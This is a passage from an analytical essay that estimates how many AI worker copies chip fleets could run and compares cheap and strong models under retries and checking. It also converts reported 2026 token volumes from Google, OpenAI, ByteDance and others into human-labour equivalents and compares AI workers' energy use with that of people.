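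Specialized chips can be better for running copies at high speed. Some makers, such as Cerebras, keep parameters in memory built into the processor, which is much faster but holds far less. An estimate based on Nvidia's current chips may therefore understate how many fast copies a future fleet could run.

### AI 2027's copies

AI 2027 assumes that its leading company has specialized chips and uses 6% of its computing power to run AI researchers. For each quarter of 2027, the forecast uses a point between its slow and fast settings. The last column converts the total output using the thinking rate.

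| Quarter of 2027 | Chips | Model parameters | Copies | Tokens a second each | People thinking continuously |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4,000 | 10 trillion | 300,000 | 230 | 8 million |
| Second | 6,000 | 10 trillion | 400,000 | 290 | 14 million |
| Third | 8,000 | 5 trillion | 500,000 | 360 | 21 million |
| Fourth | 10,000 | 2 trillion | 600,000 | 430 | 31 million |

The first-quarter figure depends on copies running much faster with little loss of total output. In the slow setting, 4,000 chips would run 1.76 million copies, which together would write 79 million tokens a second. In the forecast, copies run five times as fast, but total output falls only 13%, to 69 million tokens a second. Steinhardt's rule would leave about 150,000 copies at that speed, and the losses measured on Nvidia chips would leave fewer. But each of the projected chips is about 60 times the size of an H100,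 so it might avoid some of the delays that slow today's clusters.

The fourth-quarter figure is less sensitive to this assumption. By then, the model has a fifth as many parameters, which should allow much more output from each chip, yet forecast output per chip rises by only half. The larger risk is that the model doesn't shrink. In the forecast, it shrinks this much within a year while improving from a median human researcher to a vastly superintelligent one, because AI researchers make its algorithms far more efficient. Without that progress, the company would have to run a larger model on the same chips.

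The forecast's summary gives a higher number for the end of 2027, about a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed. At the thinking rate, 430 tokens a second is about 51 times human speed, but the summary assumes that people think faster, so its 50 times human speed comes to about 670 tokens a second. A million copies at that speed would write 670 million tokens a second, 2.6 times the fourth-quarter total. Even at 430 tokens a second, they would write 1.7 times that total.

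Part of the gap may arise because the table gives quarterly averages, while the summary describes the end of the year. Total output grows 43% between the third and fourth quarters, so half a quarter's growth would add about 20%, which still leaves the summary well above the table. The figure of 600,000 copies is the better one to use because the forecast gives the number of chips, model size and speed behind it.

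## Many copies of a cheap model or fewer copies of a strong one

The number of copies a fleet of chips can run depends on the model, and a stronger model usually takes more computation per token. The count of 570 million simultaneous streams on Nvidia's Blackwell chips was for Kimi K2.6.

In May 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 8 points higher than Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 on Epoch's capabilities index, and its price per output token was 7.5 times as high. Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI's models cost about half their price to run and that Moonshot sells Kimi K2.6 close to cost. If so, GPT-5.5 costs about 3.75 times as much to run as Kimi K2.6. GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller OpenAI model, had about the same price as Kimi K2.6, so by the same guess it costs about half as much to run. The table applies these ratios to the same chips, with 8,000 tokens of input per request.

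| Model | Running cost per token (Kimi K2.6 = 1) | Simultaneous streams |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | about 0.5 | 1.1 billion |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 | 570 million |
| GPT-5.5 | about 3.75 | 150 million |

Prices in late 2026 cover a wider range. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* lists $50 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Astra, its strongest model, $10 for GPT-6.1 Sol and $0.50 for GPT-6 Luna. If prices were proportional to running costs, chips that could run a million copies of Astra could run 5 million of Sol or 100 million of Luna. OpenAI claims that Sol nearly matches Astra on coding, computer use and professional work. In November, OpenAI cut the price to $40 for the next version of Astra and kept Sol at $10, according to Exame's *GPT-6.2 Astra e Sol* (2026), so Astra now costs four times as much as Sol.

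### Why price is not cost

A company can change a model's price without changing the model. In July 2026, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna from $6 to $1.20 per million output tokens. OpenAI credited better efficiency, but Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) also mentions pressure from cheaper Chinese models. *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (Woolf, 2026) points out that without the cut, Luna would have offered worse value than DeepSeek V4 Pro on OpenAI's own chart. An analyst who inferred running costs from prices would have counted five times as many copies of Luna after the cut, but nobody outside OpenAI knows how much of that increase came from better efficiency.

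One model can also have several prices. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at $40 per million output tokens, but $20 for batched requests and $80 for a mode that writes up to 2.5 times as fast. Some of this difference reflects real costs, since faster copies produce less output per chip. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon started at $10 and was due to double in price at the end of November, a change that is harder to explain by the cost of running the model.

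Even an accurate cost per token would not give the cost of a task, because models use different numbers of tokens for the same task. GPT-6 Astra's output tokens cost two thirds more than GPT-5.6 Sol's. But the testing company Artificial Analysis, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, found that the two models cost about the same on coding tasks at their highest settings, and that Astra scored 2 points higher. OpenAI says it trained Astra to finish tasks with fewer tokens and fewer retries.

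The price gap between models also depends on the kind of token. Astra costs five times as much as GPT-6.1 Sol for new input and for output, but ten times as much for input that the chips have already processed and stored. An agent's call might reuse 139,000 stored tokens, read 1,100 new ones and write 1,000. That call would cost about 20 cents with Astra and 2.6 cents with Sol, nearly an eightfold difference.

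The cost per task is therefore a better guide than the price per token, though it still includes profit. According to OpenAI figures reported in Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s new GPT-6.1 Sol gets surprisingly close to Astra*, Sol matched Astra on one coding test at about a fifth of the cost and came within 2.1 percentage points of it on a computer-use test at about a seventh of the cost.

### When someone can check the answers

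If an employer can recognize a correct answer, it can discard failures and try again. The cheap model then completes more tasks on the same chips if its compute per attempt divided by its success rate is lower than the strong model's. If the strong model succeeds 80% of the time and the cheap model uses a fifth as much compute per attempt, the cheap model breaks even at a success rate of 80% ÷ 5 = 16%. Chips that can run 1,000 attempts an hour with the strong model complete 800 tasks. With the cheap model, they can run 5,000 attempts and complete 800 tasks at a 16% success rate or 1,500 at 30%.

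On a test of scientific work, Astra solved 68.1% of the tasks at $23.80 per task, or about $35 per solved task. GPT-6.1 Sol cost $5.47 per task, so it would be cheaper per solved task if it solved more than about 16% of them. It probably does, since OpenAI describes it as close to Astra on scientific research.

Checking raises the break-even point because the cheap model produces more wrong answers to check. The table assumes that an attempt costs $5 with the strong model and $1 with the cheap one.

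| Cost of checking one attempt | Success rate the cheap model needs |
|---|---|
| nothing | 16% |
| $1 | 27% |
| $5 | 48% |
| $50 | 74% |

When a person checks the work, the last row may be the most realistic. The cheap model then has to be almost as reliable as the strong one, and its lower running cost hardly matters.

Urgent work also needs a higher success rate per attempt. If each attempt succeeds 16% of the time, five simultaneous attempts have only a 58% chance of producing at least one correct answer. Each attempt would have to succeed about 28% of the time to match the strong model's 80%.

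These calculations assume that a failed task is worth retrying. If the cheap model's success rate on a task is zero, running more copies of it won't help.

### When mistakes add up

In long tasks, a small difference in reliability can outweigh a large difference in cost. Suppose that each step of a task depends on the one before, and nobody notices a mistake until the end. The strong model gets 95% of steps right and the cheap one gets 80%:

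| Steps in the task | Strong model finishes correctly | Cheap model finishes correctly | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 80% | 1.2 |
| 5 | 77% | 33% | 2.4 |
| 10 | 60% | 11% | 5.6 |
| 20 | 36% | 1% | 31 |

If the cheap model uses a fifth as much computing power per step, it is the better choice for tasks of up to nine steps. For longer tasks, the strong model completes more of them on the same chips, even if the employer can restart a failed task from the beginning. If a failure does damage, such as deleting a customer's records, the strong model is also the better choice for some shorter tasks.

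Checking each step reverses the result. If a free, perfect test catches every failed step so the model can repeat it, the cheap model needs an average of 12.5 attempts in total to finish ten steps, and the strong one needs 10.5. The cheap model finishes the task for about a quarter of the strong model's cost.

### Experiments with more attempts and longer reasoning

Early evidence comes from *Trading off compute in training and inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023), which compared several ways of using more computation per answer to make up for less training. When a program could easily check answers, as in coding problems and formal proofs, using up to a million times as much computation per answer could make up for a thousandfold reduction in training. When answers were hard to check, using about 28 times as much could make up for a tenfold reduction, but no more. Villalobos and Atkinson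 expect few economically important tasks to be so easy to check.

More recent experiments also depend on checking the results. In the 2025 experiment that replaced long reasoning with several short attempts at mathematical proofs, a program picked out the correct answers. Wen and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both ran research agents whose methods could be scored. All nine of Wen and colleagues' agents used the same strong model, Claude Opus 4.6, so their success doesn't show whether a larger group of agents using weaker models could do as well.

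Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, grouped models by the computation used to train them and compared their scores as they reasoned for longer, using more tokens. Models trained with about 10^25 FLOP used 111,300 tokens to score 70% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Models trained with about 10^24 FLOP used 1.6 million, 14 times as many, although the article gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or 25-fold.

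The weaker models probably need less computation per token. If they have about a third as many parameters, as the Chinchilla rule suggests, they still use about 4.5 times as much computation in total to reach the same score. The same chips would then do more work with the stronger model, even though they could run fewer copies of it. However, models trained with more computation also tend to be newer, so better training methods may explain part of the gap.

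Comparing two open models that OpenAI released on the same day avoids this problem. The larger, gpt-oss-120b, took nine times as much computation to train as gpt-oss-20b but uses only 1.4 times as many parameters per token (5.1 billion compared with 3.6 billion). It scored higher at every token budget. It also gained about five times as much from each additional token on a scientific coding test, though the smaller model gained more on tau2-bench. Ruiloba Portilla suggests that the smaller model does well when the problems are easy enough for it. In every period the article covers, scores stopped rising beyond some number of tokens, so extra reasoning can make up for only a limited amount of missing training.

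### Trading training for running costs

Villalobos and Atkinson estimate that, for most language tasks, a developer can cut training computation tenfold by using 10 to 100 times as much computation per answer. If the better-trained model already exists, using the less-trained one this way is worse for a fixed number of chips, because they would complete only a tenth to a hundredth as many tasks. The approach makes sense for a developer that can't afford the larger training run or needs only a few very good answers.

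A developer can also make the reverse trade by training a smaller model on more data than the Chinchilla rule recommends. By one estimate, 100 times as much training computation could cut the computation needed to run a model to a tenth at the same performance, so the same chips could run ten times as many copies.

In a simpler example from Epoch AI, a developer uses 10^26 FLOP to train a model and another 10^26 to run it. The developer can double its output by running twice as many copies, or by doubling the training compute to get a model that does twice as much with the same inference compute. Both options bring the total to 3 × 10^26 FLOP, but the second also leaves the developer with a better model for later use. This tradeoff between training and inference compute works only within a limited range. In Villalobos and Atkinson's tests on the board game Hex, it disappeared as the programs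 approached perfect play.

They conclude that companies will offer the public models that are cheap to run and may use far more computation per answer for their own research. If so, the most numerous AI workers will not be the most capable ones. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, adds that a rapid shift toward spending more on running models would make openly released models somewhat less important, because few of the people who can download them have the chips to run them at their best.

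### Whether mediocre AIs will come first

A researcher at Open Philanthropy argued on an online forum that many mediocre or specialized AIs will change the world before AIs that are broadly better than human experts do. The argument starts from how many copies of a model its training chips can run. If developers trained a model for a year on a quarter of the GPUs and TPUs that existed at the time, the same chips could then generate about 23 million tokens a second.

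That would be 2,300 tokens a second for each of the roughly 10,000 employees of the leading AI laboratories. To match the whole workforce, each token would need to contribute only as much work as a person does in 1/2,300 of a second. AIs could therefore overtake human researchers as a group while each AI was still much worse than a human researcher. They could do this by reasoning for longer, dividing up problems and choosing among many attempts. Because their abilities are uneven, they might also overtake people at some kinds of task before others.

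The researcher acknowledges that the argument assumes numbers or speed can make up for a lack of ability. If research depends on an insight that the model never produces, people will keep doing most of it until a better model is available. The results with scored methods support the argument for problems whose solutions a program can score, but they are weak evidence that it holds for choosing which problems to work on.

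A reader objected that longer reasoning can make a model better at hard problems, so users may get a few capable but expensive AIs instead of many mediocre ones. The researcher replied that a long chain of weak steps is still a lot of mediocre thinking. The disagreement hardly matters for counting workers, because a thousand short streams use about the same computing power as one stream a thousand times as long.

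### Mixed fleets

A fleet can mix models. In *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*, Franzen (2026) describes a division of labor in which Luna extracts and summarizes information, Sol does routine coding and Astra takes the hardest jobs. If Luna handled 70% of the output tokens, Sol 25% and Astra 5%, the average price would be $5.35 per million output tokens instead of Astra's $50. The same budget would pay for about nine times as much output as Astra alone, but nearly half the money would still go to Astra. Making Luna free would raise total output by only 7%.

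Users who don't know in advance which tasks are hard can give every task to the cheap model first and send its failures to the strong one. If the cheap model costs a fifth as much, this saves money when it solves more than 20% of the tasks, assuming that failures are easy to detect and the strong model can solve them all. If the cheap model solves half, the average cost falls by 30%.

A strong model can also direct cheap ones by planning the work, handing out the steps and checking the results. In the ten-step task, let a step cost $5 with the strong model and $1 with the cheap one, and let the strong model charge $1 to check a step. If the check catches nine mistakes out of ten and never rejects correct work, the costs per correctly finished task are:

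- **Strong model without checks:** about $84
- **Strong model with checks:** about $66
- **Cheap model with the strong model checking:** about $31

The mixed fleet finishes more than twice as many tasks as either alternative. This result depends on checking being much cheaper than doing the work. If a check cost $5, the mixed fleet's cost would rise to about $94, more than the strong model costs without checks.

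The computation that the strong model uses for directing also limits the gain. If directing takes a tenth of the computation that the strong model would need to do the whole job itself, a mixed fleet can complete at most ten times as many jobs, even if the cheap copies use no computation. If the cheap copies do the other 90% with a fifth of the computation that the strong model would need for it, the fleet can complete about 3.6 times as many jobs, or about 2.2 times as many if the cheap copies need twice as many attempts.

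Epoch AI expects that if demand for tokens outgrows the supply of chips, companies may reserve their largest models for the most productive work, such as coding, and serve everyday users with smaller ones. The number of copies running would then be a misleading estimate of the number of human-equivalent workers. For example, chips that could run 1,400 copies of a strong model might instead run 500 of them directing 4,500 copies of a smaller one. If it took one director and nine helpers to do one person's job, those 5,000 copies would do the work of 500 people.

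## What today's usage amounts to in human labor

The estimates so far describe how many AI workers the chips could run, but AI companies also report how many tokens their models actually process. If we convert these totals in the two ways that Epoch AI converted OpenAI's capacity, AI in early 2026 was doing the work of between 6 million and 200 million people. The evidence on finished work suggests the true figure is near the bottom of that range.

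### Reported token volumes

Google's models processed 980 trillion tokens a month across all its products in July 2025 and over 1.3 quadrillion by October, according to the company's *Q3 earnings call*. The figure for May 2026 was over 3.2 quadrillion a month, or about 1.2 billion a second, according to PC Gamer's *AI Mode has been a revelation, our biggest upgrade to Search ever*.

Google also reports a narrower total that covers only its API. In May 2026 the API handled about 28 trillion tokens a day, about a quarter of the 107 trillion across all Google products, according to Huxiu's *中国日均Token调用量突破500万亿，统计口径与商业价值引发讨论* (2026). The API's rate was 22 billion tokens a minute in July, according to Google's chief executive (Pichai, 2026, *Q2 2026 earnings call*), and had reached 32 billion by October, according to AdExchanger's *Google Earned More Than $100 Billion In Ad Revenue Last Quarter*.

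OpenAI publishes token counts only for its API, which excludes ChatGPT. OpenAI (2025) reported that the API processed 6 billion tokens a minute in October 2025, or 8.6 trillion a day, and Huxiu reports over 15 billion a minute for April 2026. The October figure is more than twice what Epoch AI assumed for the API when it estimated OpenAI's output from usage, but most of those tokens were probably input tokens.

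The largest company total comes from ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. Its Doubao models handled over 120 trillion tokens a day in March 2026, according to TechNode's *Doubao surpasses 120 trillion daily tokens as usage doubles in three months* (2026). In June they handled 180 trillion a day, according to TMTPost's *Doubao Model Daily Token Usage Hits 180 Trillion* (2026).

China's national count is harder to interpret. It was 140 trillion tokens a day in March, according to Global Times' *China’s daily AI token use surges to 140 trillion* (2026), and over 500 trillion in June, according to TechNode's *China’s daily AI token usage tops 500 trillion as compute demand grows* (2026). If both counts include all of Doubao's tokens, usage in the rest of China grew from about 20 trillion to 320 trillion tokens a day in three months. Some companies have grown very fast (MiniMax, a Chinese developer,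 used 20 times as many tokens in July as in January), but with a sixteenfold rise across the rest of the country, the count probably also became broader. Huxiu suspects that it covers many kinds of AI products and services, not only API calls.

Epoch AI quotes an estimate by Exponential View, a technology newsletter, that all providers worldwide process 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter, or about 5 billion a second. CnTechPost's *ByteDance daily token usage tops 100 trillion as AI race heats up* (2026), published in March, describes ByteDance's cloud arm as the third company in the world to pass 100 trillion tokens a day. Three companies at that level would together process at least about 3.5 billion tokens a second, which makes the worldwide estimate plausible.

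| Whose tokens | Date | What the figure counts | Tokens a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | May 2026 | all its products | 1.2 billion |
| Google | October 2026 | API only | 530 million |
| OpenAI | April 2026 | API only | 250 million |
| ByteDance | June 2026 | Doubao models | 2.1 billion |
| China | June 2026 | national count, coverage unclear | 5.8 billion |
| Meta's employees | April 2026 | their use of Claude models | 23 million |
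| All providers | early 2026 | Exponential View's estimate | 5.1 billion |

Adding these rows together would count some tokens twice. For example, the 60 trillion tokens that Meta's employees used in a month also belong in Anthropic's total. When a Chinese model runs on an American company's cloud, either company or either country might count its tokens.

### From tokens to people

Most of these totals include the tokens that models read. Epoch AI assumes that, in general use, models read eight tokens for every one they write. It bases this partly on data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, where the average query had about 6,000 tokens of input and 800 of output. At that eight-to-one ratio, models would have written about 570 million of Exponential View's 5.1 billion tokens a second, or one ninth.

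The models write about 2 trillion tokens an hour. At the thinking rate of 8.4 tokens a second, that is as much as 68 million people thinking around the clock, or about 200 million on eight-hour days. The software conversion of 100,000 to 1 million tokens per human-hour gives much less, 2 to 20 million people working around the clock, or 6 to 62 million on eight-hour days.

The ratio of reading to writing affects the estimate as much as the choice of conversion does. The table shows the equivalent number of people working eight-hour days for three ratios, and for a count that treats every token as work.

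| Tokens counted | Tokens a second | People at the thinking rate | People at the software rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, read or written | 5.1 billion | 1.8 billion | 56–560 million |
| Written, if models read 3 for each | 1.3 billion | 460 million | 14–140 million |
| Written, if models read 8 for each | 570 million | 200 million | 6–62 million |
| Written, if models read 25 for each | 200 million | 71 million | 2–21 million |

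The top row is not a believable estimate of labor, because it would mean that AI did as much thinking as half of all employed people. The software rate doesn't belong in that row either, because Epoch AI priced the 100,000 to 1 million tokens as output. The 25-to-1 ratio is typical of coding agents. As agents account for more of the total, a larger share of it is reading, so the same total represents less work.

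Thompson compares the models' output with everything people say and write, which he puts at 176 trillion tokens a day. In February 2026 he projected that models would overtake people by June. If models read three tokens for each one they write, as he assumes, the mid-2026 totals for China and Google alone include about 150 trillion written tokens a day, so his projection was probably right or nearly right. If models read eight tokens for each one they write, the same totals include only 67 trillion written tokens.

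These totals have grown since. Google's API traffic rose about 1.7-fold between May and October 2026. NDTV Profit's *DeepSeek To MiniMax* reported a weekly total of 47 trillion tokens for OpenRouter in mid-June, and Global Times' *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* reported 172 trillion in early October. Estimates for late 2026 might therefore be two to four times those in the table.

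### What fills the totals

Many of the tokens went to work that no one would have paid a person to do. Epoch AI thinks Google produces so many mainly because it writes summaries for search results. By the eight-to-one ratio, Google's models wrote about 130 million tokens a second in May, equal to the thinking of 46 million people working eight-hour days. But a search summary saves its reader only a minute or two of clicking.

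A company's token total can also rise when the number of requests does not. Thompson notes that Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used 17 times as many tokens per request as the model before it, because it reasons before it answers. A conversion based on tokens would count 17 workers where it had counted one, for the same number of requests. The Decoder's *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month* therefore argues that the totals mostly measure computing effort, not usage or practical value.

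Some tokens aren't text. *How China overtook the US in AI token usage*, an article from the Shanghai University of Finance and Economics, names AI-generated video as the main driver of China's total. A video token represents a small piece of moving picture, so dividing the number of video tokens by a rate of verbal thought is meaningless. A generated clip might replace days of work by a film crew, or it might be a joke that someone made in a minute.

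Cheap models account for much of the rest. In OpenRouter's figures for early October, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash processed 41 trillion tokens in a week, while Claude Opus 5.5, one of Anthropic's strongest models, processed 5 trillion. Three inexpensive "Flash" models together handled 38% of the total. OpenRouter's customers are probably more sensitive to price than most, but revenue shows a similar pattern. According to Huxiu, ByteDance's AI models were bringing in about $4 billion a year in July, a tenth of OpenAI's revenue, although they processed eight times as many tokens as OpenAI's API. By these figures, OpenAI earned 80 times as much per token. Part of that gap exists because OpenAI's revenue includes ChatGPT, while the API token count doesn't. If OpenAI's total token count were four times its API traffic, as Google's is, the gap would still be 20-fold.

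Token counts also include text that agents read repeatedly, and drafts and failed attempts that nobody uses. The heaviest users show how far these can inflate a count. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company's top user goes through about 100 billion tokens a month, according to Axios' *Sam Altman dishes on OpenAI's top token user* (2026). That is more than 1 trillion tokens a year, which only about 500 of Google's cloud customers had reached by July, according to Pichai. Dividing the user's daily total by 240,000 tokens per person gives nearly 14,000 people. Counting only written tokens, assuming 25 are read for each one written, reduces this to about 530, and the software rate gives 16 to 160. Even 160 is hard to take literally, because one person would have to assign all those workers' tasks and use what they produced.

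Epoch AI estimates that Meta's 85,000 employees each used about 1 million written tokens a day. That equals four AI workers per employee at the thinking rate, or between an eighth of a worker and one and a quarter at the software rate. Meta has since joined Amazon, Cisco, Uber and Walmart in capping its employees' use of AI or steering them to cheaper models, according to NDTV Profit. A company would be unlikely to ration AI if it were getting four extra workers per employee for a small fraction of a salary. The caps fit better with an eighth of a worker per employee, at a cost that managers notice and with benefits they can't easily see.

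### Agents running at once

Counting running agents avoids having to convert from tokens, but few companies publish such counts. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that roughly 30,000 agents run at any one time on its most-used internal research platform. If each worked at a person's speed and never stopped, they would match about 90,000 people working eight-hour days.

How much work they do depends on what "running" means. If Anthropic's figure counts open sessions, and these are idle as often as the sessions of Microsoft's research agent, the model is working in only about 1,700 of them at any given time.

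Counting tokens gives a rough check. Claude Opus 4.7 writes about 40 tokens a second, and coding agents that don't have to wait for a person write about 41% of the time. At those rates, 30,000 agents would write about 490,000 tokens a second. By the software conversion, that equals the output of 5,000 to 53,000 people working eight-hour days. But research agents spend more time waiting for experiments. In the *Athanor* project they wrote 3.6% of the time, which would lower the result to 500 to 5,000 people. That could still be a large addition to a research staff, if the agents' work is as useful as a researcher's.

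If each agent spends 41% of its time writing, the 570 million tokens that the world's models write each second would be enough to occupy about 35 million agents, more than a thousand times as many as Anthropic reported. But most of those tokens go to searches, chats and other short requests, so the number of agents doing sustained work is probably far lower.

### Finished work

OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning about $105 billion a year by the end of July, according to Huxiu. That would pay about a million people $50 an hour for a 2,000-hour year. Customers presumably expect at least their money's worth, so the part they spend on work gives a rough lower bound on how much work AI does. AI could be doing much more, because it is cheaper than people. At Epoch AI's price of $1 to $10 per human-hour of software work, the same money buys 5 to 50 million worker-years. This is close to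 the 6 to 62 million estimated from the token totals, but the match is weak support because both ranges assume that an hour of work takes 100,000 to 1 million tokens.

The amount of work people complete with AI's help is better evidence. The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found in a 2026 study that AI had raised developers' coding activity by up to 180%, but the number of software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. So 100 developers with AI do the work of up to 280 without it if we measure coding activity, but of 130 if we measure releases.

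Part of the gap could exist because some of the extra code hasn't been released yet, or because releases have become larger and better. But people still have to decide what to build, then review, test and integrate the code, and AI that speeds up the writing gives them more to review. The flat downloads are ambiguous because users have limited time for new software, however good it is.

Epoch AI cites a 2025 survey in which 47% of developers used AI every day. If that share of the world's 30 million software engineers finished 30% more work, in line with the gain in releases, AI added the equivalent of about 4 million engineers. If all of them did, it added 9 million. Token totals imply the equivalent of 6 to 62 million workers, but that range covers all uses of AI, not just software. If a fifth of the tokens went to software, the range for software would be about 1 to 12 million, which is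 consistent with the estimates from releases. If most of the tokens went to software, the software conversion would have to be near the high end of its range to match them, at around a million tokens per hour of human work.

Google claims similar gains. Teams working on Chrome, Ads and Search used its Gemini 4 Argon model to ship 35% more code with 30% fewer errors, according to Free Press Journal's *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search*. Google is describing its own product, and the figures measure code rather than what the code achieves, but shipped code has at least passed review.

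Pichai gives an example of a much larger gain, a Chrome team that expects to finish a two-year project in three months. The project is a refactoring, which means rewriting a program without changing what it does. That suits AI unusually well, because the team already knows what the program should do and can test the new version against the old one. Few projects can be checked so thoroughly, so eightfold gains on some projects are consistent with an average gain of around a third.

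## Energy per worker in brains and in chips

AI workers need electricity as well as chips, so the power supply also limits how many could run. Whether they use more or less energy than people depends partly on how much supporting equipment the comparison includes.

### What a person uses

A human brain uses about 20 watts, or half a kilowatt-hour (kWh) a day. It needs a body to feed and cool it, and the whole body uses about 100 watts, or 2.4 kWh a day, which people get from roughly 2,000 kilocalories of food. People also use energy while they rest and sleep, so eight hours of work requires the full day's 2.4 kWh.

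A modern economy uses far more power per person. The world used 28,600 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks*. That averages about 400 watts per person, or 930 watts per employed person. When all fuels are counted, the average is more than 2,000 watts per person worldwide and roughly 9,000 in the United States.

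Much of this energy heats homes, moves people around and makes the things they buy. People would still use most of it if an AI took over their jobs, so electricity for AI workers would mostly add to the world's energy use.

### What a chip uses

The closest counterpart to the brain is the chip on its own. Nvidia's GB200 uses about 1,200 watts, or about 470 watts per H100-equivalent. Epoch AI estimates that the rest of the server multiplies this by 1.53, switches and other computing equipment by 1.14, and cooling, lighting and electrical losses by 1.4. Together these multiply the chip's power by 2.44, so a data center full of GB200s needs about 1,160 watts per H100-equivalent. A data center full of H100s needs about 2,000 watts per chip, with the same allowance for cooling, lighting and electrical losses.

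The average for existing chips lies in between. Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips sold through 2025 would need about 30 gigawatts, including cooling and networking. They amount to 20 million H100-equivalents, so each would need about 1,500 watts. The figure for OpenAI's fleet is almost the same. Its 1.74 million H100-equivalents need 1.9 gigawatts before cooling and losses, or about 1,530 watts each with those included. The match is only weak confirmation, because both estimates rely on similar equipment specifications.

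Some published figures are much lower. *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (The Decoder, 2026) reports that the hardware requires over 10 gigawatts, but doesn't mention that this covers only the chips. That is about 670 watts per H100-equivalent, less than half of what a data center needs for each one.

AI 2027 forecast in April 2025 that whole data centers would need 750 watts per H100-equivalent that year and 700 in 2026. The forecast now looks too low because, by Epoch AI's later figures, a GB200's computing equipment alone needs 826 watts per H100-equivalent, before any cooling.

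### Two answers for one worker

If a worker needs 10^15 FLOP/s, Carlsmith's estimate, one H100-equivalent is enough at full utilization. It uses 1,500 watts, as much as 75 human brains or 15 human bodies. Eight hours of work takes 12 kWh.

Real chips do less useful work than that. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's 480,000 inference H100-equivalents could perform 10^25 FLOP a day, or about 2.4 × 10^14 useful FLOP/s each. At that rate, a worker would need about four of them, which use 6,200 watts, or 50 kWh in eight hours. An average American household uses 29 kWh a day (Ostrovsky 2026, *What you need to know about AI energy use*). The 50 kWh figure is probably somewhat too high, because it assumes that the chips always draw their maximum rated power, and chips draw less while waiting for data.

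The other estimate of energy per worker uses the 7 million digital workers in Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*. The same 480,000 H100-equivalents need about 720 megawatts, or about 100 watts per worker around the clock. Each worker does one eight-hour workday's worth of work every 24 hours, so that work takes about 2.5 kWh. At AI 2027's 750 watts per H100-equivalent, it would take about 1.2 kWh.

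The table puts people and AI workers on the same basis, with the energy for eight hours of work averaged over the whole day.

| Who does the work | Average watts | kWh per workday |
|---|---|---|
| Person, brain only | 20 | 0.5 |
| Person, whole body | 100 | 2.4 |
| Person, world electricity use per employed person | 930 | 22 |
| AI, Epoch's 7 million workers | 100 | 2.5 |
| AI at 10^15 FLOP/s, full utilization | 500 | 12 |
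| AI at 10^15 FLOP/s, OpenAI's estimated utilization | 2,100 | 50 |

The match in power use between Epoch's AI workers and the human body is a coincidence. Each worker would use 1,800 watts at one end of Epoch's 90% interval and 2.4 watts at the other. The brain-based figure is even less certain. At 10^13 FLOP/s, the low end of Carlsmith's range, a copy running on OpenAI's chips would use about 60 watts, less than a human body, but at 10^17 FLOP/s it would use about 620 kilowatts.

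The two answers also cover different work. Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s should be enough for any mental task, but Epoch's count covers only tasks that GPT-5 can complete. A person's 2.4 kWh powers a whole day at work, including meetings and judgment calls, while the AI's 2.5 kWh powers eight hours' worth of debugging or similar tasks. The comparison is fair for those tasks, but it doesn't show how much energy an AI would need to do the whole job.

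### What coding agents use

Estimates for agents in everyday use provide a rough check. Skeptical Science's *The real energy use of agentic AI* puts a coding agent's energy use at about 150 watt-hours per prompt, with a range of 60 to 290. That is roughly 600 times as much as a typical chat prompt uses.

The climate scientist Zeke Hausfather typed 1,138 prompts into Claude Code over eight weeks, according to Fast Company Middle East. At 150 watt-hours each, they would have used about 170 kWh, or 4.3 kWh per working day. By Epoch's median, that is enough for an AI to do nearly 14 hours of human work a day. Someone who uses agents heavily could get that much done, but the prompt count doesn't show how long the work would have taken a person.

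A 2026 white paper from the company Watershed, described by Skeptical Science, gives 50 to 500 watt-hours for a task with 5 to 50 calls to a leading model. Ritchie's *How much electricity does AI consume?* gives a lower range for agents and reasoning models, from several to tens of watt-hours per task. The difference may come mostly from task length, since Ritchie's range draws on an IEA method that assumes four to six calls to the model. Sessions in *TraceLab* averaged about 84 calls, so even the higher range may be too low for long coding sessions.

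### Starting from the work to be done

An engineer's 2026 analysis on an online forum works in the opposite direction. It starts with an amount of human work for AI to do and estimates the electricity needed. Its central assumptions are:

- a workday takes about 12 million tokens, at $1.40 per million, which comes to about $17
- the AI company spends 60% of that, or $10, on running the model
- electricity makes up 12% of the running cost, or $1.20
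- at 6 cents per kWh, $1.20 buys 20 kWh

A billion such workers would use about 5,000 TWh a year, more than a sixth of the electricity the world used in 2025.

The result depends most on the number of tokens per workday, which the author calls poorly measured. The first version of the analysis assumed 140 million tokens at $5 per million, or $700 per workday. A reader then pointed to records of real analyst work, where the tokens for about eight hours' worth of tasks had cost $7 to $30. The author switched to roughly 10 million tokens at $1 per million, which cut the cost, and with it the estimated electricity, about 70-fold.

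Epoch AI's median implies 2.7 million tokens per workday, less than a quarter of the forum estimate. However, the two analyses count different kinds of tokens. Most of the tokens in the analyst's work were stored text that the model reread, which takes much less energy than writing new text. The average energy per token for one kind of work is therefore hard to apply to another.

The author suspects that analyst and software work takes AI unusually little compute, because people can divide it into parts and check the results. Work that needs more context or judgment might take tens or hundreds of millions of tokens per workday. At 100 million tokens, with the other assumptions unchanged, a workday would use about 170 kWh, compared with 50 kWh in the brain-based estimate.

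Estimating energy from prices adds another source of error, because a price cut like OpenAI's for GPT-5.6 Luna lowers the estimate even if the chips use as much electricity as before.

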